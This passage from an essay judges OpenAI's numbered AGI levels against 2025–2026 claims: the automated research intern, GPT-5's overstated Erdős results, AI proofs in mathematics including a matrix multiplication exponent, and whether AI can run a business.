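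In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher able to run its own projects. Altman was cautious about the first date, calling it "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that, when asked when AGI would arrive, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and said he would rather build the automated researcher and say exactly what that meant than find a definition of AGI to satisfy everyone.

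These goals are easier to check than the levels. In October 2026 anyone could ask whether OpenAI had its intern, but level 4 could not be called late because it had no deadline.

OpenAI may also have replaced the numbered levels with the goals. Its September 2026 post about the intern doesn't mention the levels, and no executive appears to have claimed that OpenAI reached level 4 or 5, as Altman did for levels 2 and 3. He or a colleague may have done so in a little-noticed interview, so it's too strong to say that OpenAI abandoned the levels.

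### Ten problems that were already solved

OpenAI staff announced an innovation in October 2025 and then had to retract it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks which of the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are still open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, by then OpenAI's vice-president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

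Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and mostly deleted their posts.

GPT-5's literature search was still useful. The mathematician Terence Tao thought such searches were AI's most immediate use in his field, and a tool that saves someone from re-proving a known theorem does aid invention, which is the chart's standard for Level 4. But Weil had claimed that the model worked out the solutions itself.

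### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had met the intern goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Like both wordings of level 3, this definition doesn't include a success rate. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen and defined the goal, taken the measurements and graded the result, and that no outsider could check the work. The definition also leaves out whether research got faster, although The Decoder had described the planned intern in October 2025 as a system that would significantly accelerate human research.

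OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures only running time, so it doesn't settle that question. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless presented it as more than three days of research output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest.

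Some smaller details are more convincing. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours. OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another OpenAI researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, said at DevDay on 29 September that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. The share for tasks of a few days is presumably lower. All this comes from inside OpenAI, but it fits an intern who is checked on regularly, as most human interns are.

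At the same event Altman said "We now have an AI research intern", without the phrase about OpenAI's own measurements. He had left out a similar qualification about o1 at DevDay two years earlier.

Even if OpenAI's claim is right, it is better evidence of level 3 than of level 4, because the person directing the intern supplies the idea. The goal for March 2028 is closer to level 4, since Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, so it could miss that deadline for safety reasons rather than a lack of ability.

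### Problems that really were open

Mathematics is a better test of level 4 because outsiders can check a proof. On 25 December 2025, two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, repeated Weil's mistake. They announced that AI had solved an Erdős problem, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it in 1977. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different Erdős problem, about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes both attempts. If a minor theorem counts as a novel insight, Altman's forecast came true in the first week of 2026.

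A much stronger case followed on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. The best known arrangement did only slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that none could do much better, but the model found arrangements that do.

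The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". Within weeks, people had improved the result, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. This later work is good evidence of a real innovation, because it shows that specialists found the idea worth building on.

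In August, OpenAI released ten more results from a version of its Astra model. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model. In September, a still stronger model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research. Such disputes matter for level 4 because a system that reworks someone else's unpublished idea is only aiding invention.

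### The cost of multiplying matrices

In November, OpenAI settled a question that had been open for more than fifty years. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about *n*^2.81.

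The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. By 2024, researchers had shown that it was at most about 2.371. Many experts expected it to be exactly 2, and it can't be lower because the answer has *n*² entries.

OpenAI released a proof on 2 October that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then gave a more explicit proof, which extends a construction from OpenAI's paper. It starts with polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2*z* + *z*², and a way to multiply many of them at once:

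1. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial *A* by each of *c* + 1 others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. Doing this directly takes *c* + 1 multiplications.
2. Instead, multiply *A* by the *c* differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on.
3. Multiply each result by a suitable power of *z* and add them up. Almost everything cancels, which leaves *A* × *P*₁ at the low powers of *z* and the last product at the high powers. Once we know *A* × *P*₁, the differences give us the other products one by one.
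4. If *c* is large enough, there is an empty gap between the low and high powers. Part of one more product fits in this gap, so *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 results.

The saving has a price, because the polynomials in step 2 are slightly longer than the original ones. Pass uses the method repeatedly to build a recipe for matrix blocks like Strassen's, and can get as close as he likes to the exponent

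(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10, this is about 2.367, slightly better than what decades of earlier work had achieved. As *c* grows, it falls towards 9/4.

OpenAI's paper of 24 November proves that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof, which is by contradiction. A faster method would let us repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether a list contains duplicates, until it was smaller than the minimum size proved in companion papers. OpenAI also formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

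This is clearly an innovation, and most experts expected a different answer, but no one can put it to use. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save no computation on any matrix used in practice. OpenAI's mathematics is also not always reliable. In October the company withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalized, because of a sign error.

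### Which level came first

Going by the chart, AI reached level 4 before levels 2 and 3. In December 2023, Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, in which a language model wrote many short programs and a separate program scored them and kept the best for further changes. FunSearch found new constructions for a mathematical problem about sets of points with no three in a line. That counts as aiding invention, and it came nine months before o1-preview and more than a year before Operator.

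FunSearch is a weaker case under the reported threshold, which requires the AI to come up with the innovation. It produced something new, but people chose the problem and wrote the program that judged the answers. May 2026, when the unit distance result came out, is a safer date for level 4. Agents didn't reach the level 3 threshold until around autumn 2026, even on software tasks, so level 4 came before level 3 under this wording as well, though by months rather than years.

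OpenAI's order could still turn out right if level 4 requires original ideas in many fields. The clearest successes so far are in mathematics, and mostly in a few parts of it. Quanta Magazine notes that Erdős problems tend to come from areas that are easier for language models. But by the same standard, level 3 should require agents to do many kinds of work, and they haven't managed that yet either.

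The reversal probably happened because proofs are unusually easy to check. Price, who says he can't verify the mathematics himself, asks one chatbot for a solution and a fresh one to look for mistakes, and repeats this until the checker finds none. Nobody can plan a dinner for 40 colleagues that way, because the only real test is whether the guests turn up and can eat the food.

### Whether AI can run an organization

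A reasonable test for level 5 would be a business in which, for at least a year, AI finds customers, sets prices, handles complaints and decides what to sell next, while people only own the business and sign what the law requires. A company that a person runs with the help of AI wouldn't count, even if it had no employees.

Altman's remarks in September 2026 describe the second kind of business. With GPT-6 Astra, he said, "you can start and run a small business effectively", as if you had "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". His example in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* was a man who used GPT-5.6 to write software and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. The AI replaced the programmers, but the man noticed what a small industry needed. Altman calls this the revenge of the "idea guy". That fits awkwardly with level 4, where the AI is supposed to have the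 ideas.

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. That model was far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the experiment is a poor guide to what the newer models could do.

OpenAI is a more current example, since it has the best access to its own models and a strong reason to use them. In its September post, OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. OpenAI may keep people in these roles partly for safety, so this doesn't prove AI couldn't do the work. But nothing so far suggests that AI has reached level 5, except perhaps in businesses so simple that one capable agent could run them.

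### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concluded that the term had become marketing.

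Brockman does not name a level in either report. His belief is hard to reconcile with the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work", because Astra matched professionals on only about a fifth of freelance projects. Altman had hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question about AGI, but Brockman still answered it.

Brockman also pointed out that AGI no longer triggered any terms in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In February 2026, the two companies had said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that licenses its technology to Microsoft through 2032 and continues OpenAI's payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.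 Before the change, Microsoft had good reason to demand evidence for any formal declaration of AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his statement had no effect on the contract.
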